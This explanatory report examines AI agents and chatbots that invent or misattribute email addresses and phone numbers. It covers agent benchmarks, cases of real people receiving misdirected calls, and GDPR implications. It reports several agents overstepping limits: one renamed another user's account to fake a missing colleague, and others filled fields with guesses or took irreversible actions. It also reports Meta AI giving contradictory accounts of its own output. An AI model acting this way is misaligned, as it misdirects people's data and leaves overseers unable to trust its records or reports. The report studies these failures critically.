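Academic researchers have mostly measured how well AI systems read addresses from pages, not how often the systems invent them. The most careful of these studies, *Beyond "[at]"* (Huang, Li and Liu, 2026), examined computer scientists' homepages. Simple rules extracted the address for 75.3% of the 17,712 scholars who had one. Where the rules failed, two language models from different companies read the page, and the researchers accepted an address if both models gave the same one. A third model settled disagreements. Where that failed too, an agent followed links and searched the site, and found 1,788 more addresses on 3,573 homepages.

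On 143 pages that two people had labelled independently, the system's full set of addresses matched the human answer 94.4% of the time, after weighting for how common each kind of page was. The system could also return no address, which Hunter's third prompt didn't allow, and it did so for 1,805 homepages. The 94.4% measures only how accurately the system copied addresses from the pages, because the researchers didn't test whether the mailboxes still worked.

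Huang and colleagues also estimate that a program that can decode disguised symbols such as "[at]" but can't run a page's JavaScript would find 75.3% of the scholars' addresses, while one that can do both would find 93.8%. A system that reads pages as AI Mode seems to would therefore miss nearly a fifth of the addresses. If it then relied on a pattern, it would be guessing addresses that their owners had published.

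Web-searching agents have scored about as well elsewhere. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of security research, reports that a system built by Kim and colleagues in 2025 collected email addresses with 95.9% accuracy and phone numbers with 71.4%. The system was meant to show how an attacker could gather targets for phishing, so its developers had a reason to present it favorably.

The nearest independent measurement of invention is of web links. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) tested the links that search-equipped models gave as references. The researchers counted a link as invented if it was dead and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web, had no copy of it. By that measure, the models invented between 3.0% and 8.8% of their links. These models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now old, and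 the true rates may be higher because some links that the researchers classed as out of date may also have been invented. Email addresses have no equivalent archive, so a sender can't tell from a bounce alone whether a mailbox has closed or never existed.

Huang and colleagues' labelled pages could provide the correct addresses that the two commercial tests lacked. A researcher could ask a model for those scholars' addresses from memory, then with web search, then with a lookup service, and compare each answer with the address on the scholar's own page. This test could catch an address that belongs to someone else with the same name, which a mailbox check can't do.

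## Tests in which a contact detail is missing

Hunter and BuzzStream asked AI systems directly for addresses. An outreach agent more often discovers that a contact detail is missing partway through another task, when it has drafted a message and needs to fill in the recipient. Since 2024, researchers have tested this kind of situation by giving an agent a task and simulated tools, leaving out something it needs, and recording what it does. Most of these tests cover office or computer work in general, so invented contact details are only a small part of what they measure. But the main research teams don't sell contact data, and they can see exactly what each agent did because the mailboxes and colleagues are simulated.

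### The choice at an empty field

Suppose an agent has drafted a message to Dana Whitlock, the fictional marketing director, but has no address for her. It can search for one, ask the user, stop and report the gap, or guess. The result of each choice depends on who has the address.

| What the agent does | Her address is in the contact list | Only the user has it | Neither has it |
|---|---|---|---|
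| Searches | finds it and can send | finds nothing and should ask | finds nothing and should ask |
| Asks the user | interrupts for no reason | gets the address | learns that the user can't help |
| Stops and reports the gap | leaves an easy task undone | leaves the task undone until the user replies | does the right thing |
| Fills in a guess | may reach her, a stranger or nobody | may reach her, a stranger or nobody | may reach her, a stranger or nobody |

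The agent doesn't know at the start which column applies, so it should normally search for the missing detail, then ask the user, and stop if neither provides it.

In *RealControlBench* (2026), the agent should call the tool if it has all the required arguments (the values for the tool's fields). If the user left one out, the agent should ask for it, and a scripted user then supplies it. If no available tool suits the request, the agent should decline to act.

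*UniACE* (2026) instructs its judge to distinguish four responses to a missing value: asking for it, inferring it correctly from context, explaining what is missing, and proceeding blindly. It also has the judge check whether the user explicitly stated each value in the call. Taken literally, this check would fail an agent that found Whitlock's address on her company's website. For outreach, a better check is whether the value appears in anything the agent had read.

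### How a test can score the choice

The simplest way to score these tests is to compare the final result with the correct one. This works badly for guesses, because an agent that happened to guess Whitlock's address correctly would get full marks, while an agent that asked the user would get none.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of tasks instead. One version of each task gives the agent everything it needs. The other is the same except for one change that makes it wrong to act, such as a missing value. To test the Whitlock case this way, a researcher would run the task once with her address in the contact list and once with it deleted.

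The agent passes a pair only if it sends the message when the contact detail is present and doesn't send it when the detail is missing. An agent that always sends or always refuses scores zero. An agent that ignores the request and sends with probability q passes a pair with probability q(1 − q), which is at most 25%.

For tasks that change something, a program checks whether the agent made the critical call, such as sending an email, and a language model judges whether the agent's final reply refuses or asks for clarification. The agent passes only if it did not make the call and its reply does one of these two things. It would therefore fail if it emailed a guessed address and then told the user that it was a guess, or if it stopped partway without an explanation.

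### A missing lookup tool

*ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) simulates a phone with 34 tools for contacts, messages, reminders and other functions. OpenAI's GPT-4o plays the user. In one scenario, the user wants to send a text message while the phone's cellular service is off. The agent has to ask for the details, look up the recipient in the contacts, switch the service on and send the message. For full marks, it must send the message to exactly the right phone number, but the text only has to be roughly right.

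Of the 1,032 scenarios, 224 start with an unclear or incomplete request, so the agent has to ask the user for more information. In 224 scenarios, the agent can't complete the task because the researchers removed a tool it needs to find something out, rather than a name or number that the user knew. In their example, GPT-4 had no tool for checking the current time, so it made up a time and used it in a calculation. The researchers call a forbidden step like this a "minefield", and a single one reduces the score for the whole scenario to zero.

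The scores below run from 0 to 100.

| Model | All scenarios | Agent must ask the user | Needed tool is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.0 | 74.7 | 42.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 69.2 | 67.2 | 57.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.6 | 66.6 | 22.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60.4 | 37.3 | 76.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 29.8 | 7.9 | 76.8 |

GPT-4o was the best model overall but did poorly when a tool was missing. Mistral 7B, a small open model, scored highest in those tests because it often failed to use tools at all. Lu and colleagues describe this as a side effect, not a positive outcome. A paired test like the one in *AgentAbstain* would have given Mistral little credit for avoiding the missing tool.

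One weakness of the design was that the simulated user made up information in about 7% of conversations, even after the researchers had improved its instructions. In an example from an earlier setup, the agent asked what a reminder was about, and the simulated user said it was about a doctor's appointment, which its instructions didn't mention. An agent in such a test could correctly ask for a missing phone number and get an invented one from the simulated user.

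### An address copied from the tool's description

*WorkBench* (Styles, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on 690 tasks in a simulated office with an email inbox, a calendar, a customer database and other records. The best model, GPT-4, completed 43% of the tasks. One task was to forward some emails about a staff roster to "fatima". GPT-4 could have found her address, fatima.khan@atlas.com, with a search tool, but it used fatima@example.com instead.

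Styles and Miller, two of the researchers, later explained in *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) that the tool's description contained the sample address name@example.com, which models had treated as a pattern to copy. This fits the error, since GPT-4 replaced "name" with "fatima" and kept the rest. The domain example.com is reserved for documentation, so outside the test the emails would have reached nobody. Axiom's program made a similar mistake when it accepted johndoe@email.com from a website template.

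GPT-4 made wrong changes to the simulated records (side effects) in 26% of all tasks. This isn't a rate of misdirected email. According to the original paper, side effects occurred in only 6% of the email tasks, compared with 54% of the website analytics tasks, where GPT-4 often plotted the wrong dates.

For the 2026 paper, Styles and Miller ran 24 models on a corrected version of the test. They report that models have almost stopped sending information to wrong addresses and now look up the right one. The only exception they saw was an email GPT-5.5 sent to an "@example" address. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

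| Model | Tasks completed | Tasks with side effects | Failed tasks that had side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (original 2024 test) | 43% | 26% | 46% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.7% | 1.9% | about 80% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.9% | 3.9% | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 16.7% | 66% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 38.3% | 44.3% | 72% |

In Styles and Miller's results, Claude Fable 5 failed only about 16 of the 690 tasks, but in about 13 of those it changed something it shouldn't have. These figures don't support their conclusion that the strongest agents now fail "almost entirely in harmless ways". Harmful mistakes have become much rarer, but they make up a larger share of the remaining mistakes. This is partly because newer models and software have eliminated GPT-4's most common error, which was to format tool calls wrongly and had no effect. Claude Haiku 4.5, which sent many of the AI Village emails, still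 caused side effects in about one task in six.

The improvement may also be smaller than it looks. The tasks and answers have been public since 2024, so newer models may have seen them in training, and corrections to the test alone raised GPT-4's score from 49% to 57%. In this test, the best models now search for the address they need, but it is always somewhere in the office records. The test therefore doesn't show what they do when a search finds nothing, which is the harder case for an outreach agent.

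### A colleague the agent could not find

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song et al., 2024) simulates a software firm in which agents can message colleagues, played by a Claude model, through the chat system RocketChat. In the current version of the paper, the best of twelve models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the 175 tasks.

In one task, the agent couldn't find the person it needed to question, so it changed another user's name to that person's name. Xu and colleagues present this as an example of agents creating "fake 'shortcuts'" when they don't know what to do next. The researchers don't name the model or report how often agents took such shortcuts, so the case shows only that an agent can do this.

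Any message to the renamed account would have gone to the wrong colleague. The account showed the intended recipient's name, so a check that compared it with the name in the task would have found no problem. A guessed email address leaves the company's directory intact, whereas this agent changed the record that people would use to check its work. It could make that change only because it had permission to rename other users.

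Other agents had trouble with the same chat software. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) includes an agent that couldn't work the interface, so it completed a project plan with placeholder data, assuming typical roles and salaries. Another response was to ask the user to send a file by hand to a colleague named Huang Jie. The researchers classed this as "premature abandonment", which may be fair if the agent could have sent the file itself. An outreach agent that has searched and found no address is usually right to hand the message back to the user.

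### How newer agents behave when something is missing

The paired tasks in *AgentAbstain* are the clearest test of whether recent models hold back when they should. Liu and colleagues tested 17 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and 13 of the models passed fewer than half. These scores are averages over eight kinds of problem, including missing values, failed tools and conflicting evidence, and an agent could also fail a pair by being too cautious. The 40.5% of pairs that Gemini 3.1 Pro failed is therefore not a rate of invented values. Each kind of problem has only 30 to 39 pairs, and each model tried each task once.

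Some agents noticed the problem only after they had done something irreversible. In one example, agents cancelled a flight, then found they couldn't book a suitable replacement and told the user that the rebooking had failed. An outreach agent makes the same mistake if it emails a guessed address before checking whether it is right.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) is a larger study that separated several kinds of missing information. Its team is different from the one that studied scholars' homepages. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in four harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that supplies its information and carries out its tool calls. The researchers wrote six incomplete or ambiguous versions of each of 48 tasks. They ran the original tasks and the altered versions three times with each combination of model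 and harness, for a total of 20,160 runs.

When the goal was missing or unclear, agents' task completion rate fell by 57.2 percentage points. A missing contact detail is more like missing or unclear context, such as which file or source to use. When context was missing or unclear, agents used about 66,600 more tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) than with full information, but did not succeed more often. Huang and colleagues think agents used some of the extra tokens to find and compare possible sources.

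When a rule was missing or unclear, task completion fell by only 2.1 points, but compliance with the rule fell by 73.0 points. A large drop is unsurprising, because the researchers judged the agents by rules the agents had not been fully told. Still, an operator who assumes that an agent will avoid guessed addresses without being told may be wrong, and the agent would probably finish the outreach whether or not it had been told.

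The agents could ask for clarification, but nobody answered. The researchers estimated the effect of answers by replacing each run in which an agent asked with the same agent's average result on the complete task. By this estimate, answers would have let the agents finish much of the work they left undone but would have prevented few of the rule violations, since an agent that doesn't suspect a rule exists has little reason to ask about it.

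Other studies also find that models differ in how readily they ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reviews several, including LHAW, which tested models on 285 incomplete versions of longer tasks and found that their strategies for asking varied widely. Another, HiL-Bench, penalises agents for asking too much and for failing to raise a problem.

The same agent can also fill in a field differently each time. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks with simulated contacts, email and calendar tools. On ambiguous requests, the values in the agents' tool calls overlapped 28% less from run to run than on clear ones. Yagubyan found that this variation didn't predict failure, because many of the differences were harmless, such as "Alice" and "alice" in a search. But one changed letter in a recipient's address can send the message elsewhere.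 The models are now old, but a test that runs each task only once could easily miss an occasional invented address.

These tests give conflicting results on whether more capable models show more restraint. In *WorkBench Revisited*, the models that finished the most tasks did the least damage. Liu and colleagues found that restraint was largely independent of skill at tasks, and in *ToolSandbox* the stronger models tended to do worse when a tool was missing. Differences between the tasks probably explain the conflict. In the simulated office, an agent can avoid a wrong address by searching well, and more capable models search better. An agent with no tool for finding the answer has to recognise that more effort won't help.

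### Why agents fill the field anyway

One suspected cause of guessing is that developers mark some of a tool's fields as required, so a model told to use the tool must put something in them. A prompt printed in *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) tells the model to call a particular tool, lists the required fields, and forbids it to invent missing values. The model can't follow all three instructions if a value appears in neither the request nor the earlier results. This is only an example, and it doesn't show how often such conflicts lead to guessing.

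Fatima's address is better evidence that a tool's description affects what a model writes, because the wrong domain came from the description. But the field was required and also had a sample address in it, so the case doesn't show the effect of the requirement alone. A direct test would run the same tasks with two versions of the email tool, one that requires a recipient and another that accepts either a recipient or a note explaining why it's missing.

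Software catches some invented arguments. In an example from *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* (2025), a model passed a "page_size" value to a tool that had no such field. The tool returned an error, and the model tried something else. A made-up address in a real recipient field triggers no such error.

Training may be a deeper cause. Suppose a developer trains a model on tasks scored like the simulated office, with 1 point for the correct final result and 0 for anything else. If a guessed address is right with probability p, guessing earns p points on average, while asking the user earns nothing. Guessing therefore pays however unlikely it is to be right. If asking earned r points and a wrong recipient cost c points, guessing would pay only when

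p − (1 − p)c > r.

As a made-up example, if a guess has a 40% chance of being right, a right guess earns 1 point, a wrong guess loses 1 point and asking for the missing detail earns 0.5, then guessing earns −0.2 points on average, less than asking. How far this explains the behavior of real models depends on how developers score their training tasks, and they mostly keep that scoring private.

The published evidence is indirect. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) tested requests that needed a tool the model didn't have, and reported that strengthening a model's reasoning makes it more likely to invent tools. This fits the idea that training models to solve problems can weaken their restraint, although inventing a tool is a different error from inventing an address. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), a survey, offers another explanation, that models get too little practice with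 varied and complex tools. It adds that when a plan is unclear, an agent may fabricate a value and wrongly treat the call as valid. Yagubyan suggests, but didn't test, that training is more reliable at teaching models which tools to use than which values to enter.

Training can also teach a model to ask. The agent developed in *CLEAT* (2026) asked a question on 85.6% of vague instructions in a standard set, the highest rate among the methods compared. It correctly judged whether to ask on 83.95% of vague and clear instructions combined, so it hadn't simply learned to ask about everything. The vague instructions were vague from the start, and an agent that discovers a missing address midway through a campaign may behave differently.

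Wrong argument values have proved harder to reduce than wrong tool choices. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested five methods for reducing tool errors on two small open models. All five reduced how often the models chose the wrong tool on the tool definitions the researchers had tuned the methods for. But when a model had chosen the right tool, none of the methods changed the rate of wrong argument names and values by more than 1.5 points. The correct values were always available in these tests, so the result concerns careless use of tools more than missing information.

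Operators may also discourage questions by telling an agent not to interrupt or by running it when nobody is there to answer. The models in Hunter's test almost stopped refusing when the prompt told them not to leave the email blank. In *AM-Bench*, how often agents asked for clarification varied more between harnesses than between models. This suggests that the software and instructions around a model matter at least as much as the model, though the researchers didn't isolate the effect of any particular instruction.

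Telling a model to ask isn't enough either. Every agent in *ToolSandbox* received the instruction "Don't make assumptions about what values to plug into functions", and GPT-3.5 Turbo still scored only 22.3 when a tool was missing. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models can often recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but rarely ask for clarification when asked to answer it. They asked even less when given retrieved text, whether or not the question was ambiguous. The study covered question answering rather than email, but if the same holds for outreach, an agent that has just read Harrow Tools' team page would be less likely to ask for Whitlock's address, even though the page doesn't give it.

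## Wrong phone numbers that belonged to real people

None of the wrong recipients in those tests was a real person. In another group of cases, people asked a chatbot for a phone number, usually a business's, and got one that belonged to a stranger. The chatbot only supplied the number, and a person made any call or sent any message that followed, but an agent that dialled the number would reach the same stranger.

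### A helpline for a late train

In June 2025 Barry Smethurst was waiting at Saddleworth station in northern England for a late train to Manchester. He asked Meta AI, the assistant in WhatsApp, for the customer service number of the train company, TransPennine Express. It gave him the private mobile number of James Gray, a WhatsApp user in Oxfordshire. The Guardian reported the case, and the German technology magazine t3n retold it in *Versehen oder Sicherheitsproblem?*.

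When Smethurst asked about the mobile number, the assistant's answers kept changing:

1. It avoided the question and tried to return to the correct number for TransPennine Express.
2. It replied that it had made up Gray's number.
3. It replied that the number came from a database.
4. It replied that it had generated digits in the format of a UK mobile number, without using real contact data.

None of these answers is good evidence of where the number came from, because a language model normally has no record of how it arrived at an earlier answer. The last explanation may be correct, but the assistant would probably have given an equally fluent one if it had copied the number from a web page.

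Smethurst told the Guardian that he would find an invented number more acceptable than one taken from a database. Gray wondered whether Meta's system could generate his bank details too. Gray had received no calls from people trying to reach the train company, and t3n concluded that this was probably an isolated case, but the lack of calls doesn't show that. If the assistant makes up a new number each time, its mistakes are spread over many people, and each of them gets one odd call at most.

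### What the first five digits suggest

Meta's spokesperson told the Guardian that a quick online search showed that Gray's number was publicly available and had the same first five digits as TransPennine Express's customer service number.

The shared digits are unlikely to be a coincidence. UK mobile numbers start with 07, so only three of the first five digits can vary. If all combinations were equally common, an unrelated mobile number would match the helpline's first five digits about one time in a thousand. The assistant more likely started writing the real number and went wrong partway through.

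Six digits remain after the first five, which allows a million different endings. Meta didn't disclose how many of Gray's last six digits matched, so more than one or two could have been wrong.

The number was also public, which suggests the assistant copied it. Most people's mobile numbers aren't on the web, so a random ending would rarely produce one that is. The assistant may have started with the helpline's digits and finished with those of another number in its training data that began the same way. However, reporters can more easily trace the owner of a number that is online, so such cases are also more likely to become news.

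Nobody outside Meta has established that the assistant had Gray's number stored somewhere and released it, though the case is often described as a leak. One example is OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach*, an entry in the intergovernmental organisation's database of AI incidents. An AI system wrote the entry's summary, which the OECD notes doesn't represent its official views.

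### A reporter's number given out as Meta AI's own

In 2024, strangers added Rob Price, a correspondent at Business Insider, to a WhatsApp group and started asking him questions in Spanish. As Futurism retells his account, someone in the group posted a screenshot showing his number saved as "Meta AI". Another screenshot showed Meta AI telling a user that they could save its phone number and add it to a group like any other contact. People from several South American countries then kept messaging Price, thinking he was the chatbot.

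Price suspected that the number came from his own articles, about 300 of which mentioned Facebook and printed his phone number so that readers could send him tips. If Meta trained its model on those articles, the number would have appeared near the company's name many times in the training data. That would explain why the chatbot gave the same number to different people. It also fits the 2022 finding that models memorised many email addresses but were poor at connecting them with their owners.

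A Meta spokesperson told Price that the company had trained Meta AI on publicly available information online, which is consistent with his theory but doesn't confirm it. Futurism objected that Axel Springer, which owns Business Insider, had no deal allowing Meta to train on its articles. The objection is weak, because Meta could have collected public web pages without a deal, and other sites may have copied the articles.

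The messages stopped after Price contacted Meta. The company may have blocked the number or changed the model, or the timing may have been a coincidence. Price had never managed to get the chatbot to give him the number, so he couldn't test which explanation was right.

### The complaints of 2026

Most of the 2026 press summaries trace back to an article that Eileen Guo published in MIT Technology Review in May. *Fallo de seguridad inaudito de ChatGPT y Gemini*, from the Spanish news site OKDiario, retells several of its cases. In one, a stranger messaged Daniel Abraham, a software engineer in Israel, for help with the payment app PayBox. Google's chatbot, Gemini, had given out Abraham's personal number as the app's customer service contact.

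A PayBox representative confirmed that the company offered no customer service on WhatsApp. If the user asked Gemini for a WhatsApp contact, Gemini should have replied that there wasn't one. Likewise, an outreach agent should report that it found no address when the person it is looking for has never published one.

Guo also reported one case where the chatbot gave the right number. Meira Gilbert, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, was testing Gemini when it gave her the personal mobile number of her colleague Yael Eiger, along with information about Eiger's research. According to the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (2026), Eiger, Gilbert and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva are studying how people can use chatbots to find individuals' personal information.

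Guo's article prompted Novak, a journalist at the technology site Gizmodo, to ask five chatbots for his own phone number, as he describes in *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (2026). ChatGPT gave a number he had used for many years but no longer had, with a note that it couldn't verify whether the number was current. He thinks the number came from a PDF of a government records request he made in 2016, which also contained his old address. If the phone company has since reassigned the number, anyone who calls it will reach the new customer.

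Novak then asked ChatGPT for another number for Matt Novak in California, and it gave him the number of a different Matt Novak in the Los Angeles area. An outreach agent that looks up a prospect by name and state could make the same mistake.

The other four chatbots (Grok, Claude, Perplexity and Gemini) refused to give Novak's phone number. Grok refused even when he claimed it was a matter of life and death. But Gemini had given out Abraham's number as PayBox's. A safeguard triggered by requests for a private person's number won't stop a chatbot from giving out that number when a user asks for a company's helpline.

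A 39-year-old Spanish engineer who gave only his first name, Fernando, had the longest run of wrong contacts. *El extraño caso del hombre*, in the Argentine newspaper La Nación, reports that he received at least eight calls or messages between August and October 2026 from people trying to reach businesses. The first came from an angry customer of an online pharmacy who wanted a refund. When he explained, she apologised and sent him a screenshot in which Gemini Flash, one of Google's faster models, gave his number as the pharmacy's WhatsApp contact.

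Others wrote or called about a used mountain bike, an order of mangoes in Toledo and a car wash. One woman asked about the price of a laser treatment for a gynaecological condition, and her name and profile photo appeared with the message. A wrong number can therefore also expose the sender's private information to a stranger. An agent that sends messages for a user could disclose such information without the user seeing the number.

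Fernando worried about what calls might come next, since people also ask chatbots about drugs and suicide. He couldn't easily stop the calls because he didn't know why the chatbots kept producing his number.

### Copied, altered or generated

A model can produce a wrong number by copying it from a web page or its training data, changing a digit or two of the correct number, or making one up. The table shows what evidence would point to each of these three causes and how closely the known cases match it.

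| Source | Evidence that would support it | Known cases |
|---|---|---|
| Copied | the number is on a page the chatbot opened, or in its training data | Novak's old number and Eiger's number, almost certainly; Price's, probably |
| Altered | nearly every digit matches the correct number, in the same position | none established; Gray's shares at least the first five digits |
| Generated | the number is in neither the training data nor any page the chatbot opened | none established; possibly Fernando's |

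When a chatbot gives a person's own number, as with Eiger, the match is strong evidence of copying, since a model would almost never produce all the right digits by chance. Alteration would also be easy to recognise if both numbers were public. For any ten-digit US number, 90 strings differ from it in one digit and 3,645 differ in two. Together these are about one in 2.7 million of all ten-digit strings, so a wrong number that close to the right one is hardly ever a coincidence.

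Researchers disagree about where chatbots got Fernando's number. Linda Petrini, who works on AI safety, thinks it appears on real business websites and chatbots find it there when they search. Fernando, who has had the number only since 2021, suspects it once belonged to a business and ended up in the training data. José Hernández-Orallo, a researcher at the University of Cambridge and the Polytechnic University of Valencia, thinks the models generated it, because they attached it to several unrelated businesses. Google's spokesperson also called it a hallucination (a plausible but false answer), though the published statement describes language models in general and gives no details of the case.

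Each explanation leaves something unexplained. An ordinary Google search for the number finds nothing, which counts against Petrini's explanation, though the page may have been removed or may not be indexed. Google released two new Gemini Flash models shortly before the calls began, which supports the idea that a change in the models caused them. But a Russian man looking for work as a cook got the number from OpenAI's ChatGPT. Two models that made up numbers independently would very rarely produce the same one, unless its digits formed an obvious pattern.

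A shared source would explain that case better. The businesses have little in common, so the source may be something like a website template or directory that listed the number as a placeholder, similar to the johndoe@email.com that Axiom came across. No one has found such a page with Fernando's number.

Hernández-Orallo proposed asking a chatbot about a service 10,000 times and counting how often the number comes up. Spanish mobile numbers have nine digits, and those that start with 6 alone give 100 million possibilities. If the model chose evenly among these, the number would appear an average of 0.0001 times in 10,000 answers, so even two appearances would show a strong preference. But Hernández-Orallo notes that chatbots, like people, don't invent numbers evenly. The test could therefore show that the model favoured Fernando's number, but not whether the preference came from a copied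 page or from the way the model invents numbers. To learn that, a researcher would need to repeat the questions with web search switched off and then look for the number in the training data.

Outsiders can do very little of this. They can't see whether a chatbot searched the web before it answered, and companies don't usually publish their training data. The web page may have changed, or the company may have replaced the model. The owner of the number usually sees only the calls and has to rely on strangers to send screenshots of their conversations with the chatbot. Meta had access to its own records, but its explanation to the Guardian of where Gray's number came from relied on an online search that anyone could have done.

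The remedy depends on where the number came from. Petrini advised Fernando to send removal requests to Google and OpenAI. If the number is in their data, the companies can delete it from an index or leave it out of the next round of training. If the model generates it instead, there is nothing to delete, and they would have to block the number in the model's answers.

### How often chatbots copy the number

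For well-known brands, the best available figures suggest that chatbots with web search mostly copy phone numbers from web pages. Seer Interactive, a marketing agency that sells help with appearing in AI answers, asked seven AI systems 178 questions such as "What is Chase Bank's phone number?". They gave a number 91% of the time. When a system cited a page, its number was on that page 93% of the time, so at most about 7% of those numbers were altered or invented, and some of the 7% may be cases where the page had since changed.

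The agency's headline figure, that 36% of the numbers were wrong, is much less reliable. The agency counted as wrong any number missing from the customer service pages it had collected. In one of its examples, a hotel chain has several numbers, all of which may reach the chain. The agency also reports that the least accurate system was right 68% of the time, which is inconsistent with an overall accuracy of 64% unless it calculated the two figures differently.

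A copied number can be worse than an invented one if a criminal put it on the page, because the caller reaches a scammer who is expecting the call. Seer Interactive began its study after a Reddit post showed ChatGPT giving out a scammer's number as Chase Bank's, and Petrini mentions similar numbers appearing in Google's AI summaries.

The study covered big brands with many web pages about them, while the people who contacted Fernando were looking for a bicycle shop and a car wash. The study didn't test small businesses like these, which are common targets of cold outreach, and chatbots may invent more numbers for them.

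Complaints are a poor guide to how often this happens. DeleteMe, a company that removes personal data from the web for a fee, told Guo that customer questions about generative AI had risen by 400% in seven months, according to OKDiario. The company benefits from the concern, and the percentage doesn't show how many people were affected. Repeated errors are also more likely to be reported. Price and Fernando noticed the problem because a chatbot gave out the same number repeatedly, whereas someone who gets a single wrong call will usually hang up and forget it.

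### Agents that place the calls themselves

Few public sources document AI agents dialling wrong or reassigned numbers, or asking for people who don't exist. Agents that phone businesses for ordinary users are new, and reporting on them has focused on other problems.

Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in 2026, can phone US businesses for a user to book a haircut, check whether a shop has an item or collect quotes from several contractors. The Business Times' *Meta testing a ‘human concierge’ for its new personal AI agent, Muse*, which carries a Reuters report from September 2026, reported that Meta had tested having human contractors place some of these calls. Employees objected that private information could reach the contractors by mistake, and Meta suspended the test. The report doesn't describe any calls to wrong numbers.

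A Meta vice-president wrote that, in some tests, calls made by human contractors could succeed 95% to 98% of the time, while AI calls succeeded less often. If the contractors dialled the same numbers as the AI and made no corrections, wrong numbers could explain failures in at most 2% to 5% of all calls. The rest of the AI's failures would have other causes, such as people hanging up on a machine. But a contractor who reached the wrong business might look up the right number, so the true share of wrong numbers could be higher.

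An agent can often learn more from a wrong call than from a wrong email. A disconnected number usually plays a recorded message, much like a bounce, and a stranger who answers can say at once that the number is wrong. If the agent has the right number for Harrow Tools but has invented the name of its marketing director, the receptionist can correct it. If the call goes to voicemail, nobody corrects the agent, and it may leave its user's name, number and request on a stranger's phone and record the call as complete.

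A spoken correction is also more useful if the agent removes the number from the contact list. If the agent only writes "wrong number" in its notes, another agent, or the same one in a later session, may call the stranger again. Repeated automated calls are more intrusive than stray emails, and US rules on them are stricter.

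## Privacy and marketing law when the recipient was guessed

When an agent's message reaches a stranger, it may fall under privacy law, which protects the people whose details the message contains, and marketing law, which limits how a business may contact people to sell them something. Legislators wrote the main statutes for human senders, so applying them to a guessed recipient takes some interpretation.

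Suppose Dana Whitlock of Harrow Tools has phoned Calder Software, another made-up firm, and asked for a quotation. Calder's agent prepares one with the price, Whitlock's name and mobile number, and the name of her colleague R. Batra, who will run the installation. Whitlock left no email address, so the agent guesses one. That address might belong to a different Dana Whitlock, who works in Harrow Tools' warehouse. The agent might also get the domain wrong and send the quotation to an unrelated firm whose mail server accepts any address and passes unclaimed mail to the owner, Tom Reyes.

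### Whose data the quotation exposes

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". The UK has its own version, which is nearly identical on the relevant points. Whitlock's name and number and Batra's name are personal data. The price is not, because it concerns a company, though Calder may have a contractual duty to keep it confidential. If Whitlock were a sole trader, the price would concern her personally and would probably be personal data too.

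Calder could expose less by putting a reference number in the quotation instead of names. *Beyond cyber* (2025), a briefing by the London law firm Slaughter and May, recommends this kind of substitution and cites *EDPS v SRB*, in which the EU's highest court held that such data are not personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying the people concerned, although they remain personal data for the sender. The substitution is incomplete when the address is guessed, because if the agent writes to dana.whitlock@ at the wrong firm, the address reveals Whitlock's name to Reyes.

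### Whether a wrong address is personal data

Calder's records now contain an email address for Whitlock that isn't hers. The Article 29 Working Party, which represented EU data protection regulators until 2018, concluded in its 2007 opinion on the concept of personal data that information need not be true or proven to be personal data. It reasoned that the law gives people a right to have wrong information about them corrected, and that this right would be useless if wrong information fell outside the definition. The opinion doesn't bind courts, but the argument is strong.

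The wrong address is therefore personal data about Whitlock as long as Calder's records link it to her, even if the mailbox doesn't exist. If the mailbox belongs to the other Dana Whitlock, the address is also personal data about her, and is accurate as her address. Similarly, James Gray's mobile number was his personal data when Meta AI gave it to Barry Smethurst as a train company's helpline.

A role address such as info@harrowtools.example usually doesn't identify a person. An address for a person the agent invented relates to no one, unless the name happens to match someone at the firm. Privacy law therefore applies more to careful guesses at real people's addresses than to wholly invented contacts.

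### Accuracy, and telling people where their data came from

The GDPR requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct wrong data without delay. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, advises in its guidance on AI that records should label an AI system's outputs about people as statistically informed guesses when they are guesses. On this view, Calder can keep a guessed address if it labels it as a guess. Its position is weaker if the agent saves the address as Whitlock's work email, and weaker still if the address stays there after a bounce.

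An email address can be wrong even when the intended recipient supplied it. Maples' *Spotlight on the Irish Data Protection Commission's Annual Report* describes a patient who wrote an incorrect email address on a form at a doctor's surgery. The surgery recorded it without checking and sent the patient's data, unencrypted, to a stranger. After the regulator became involved, the surgery reviewed its systems and moved from a free email account to a more secure paid service. Calder's agent had less evidence for its address than the surgery did, so it had a stronger reason to check.

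When an organisation gets personal data from somewhere other than the person concerned, Article 14 of the GDPR also requires it to tell that person who it is, why it has the data and where the data came from. It must do this within a month, and no later than its first message if it uses the data to contact the person. Axiom's disclosure fell short of an honest account of the source, which would have been that a program guessed Whitlock's address by combining her name with her employer's domain.

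A notice sent to the wrong address doesn't inform the person whose data it describes. If Calder puts its Article 14 notice in the email with the quotation, Tom Reyes will learn where Whitlock's data came from, but she won't. Calder would need to reach her another way, most easily through the mobile number she left.

### When a guess makes a sales email unlawful

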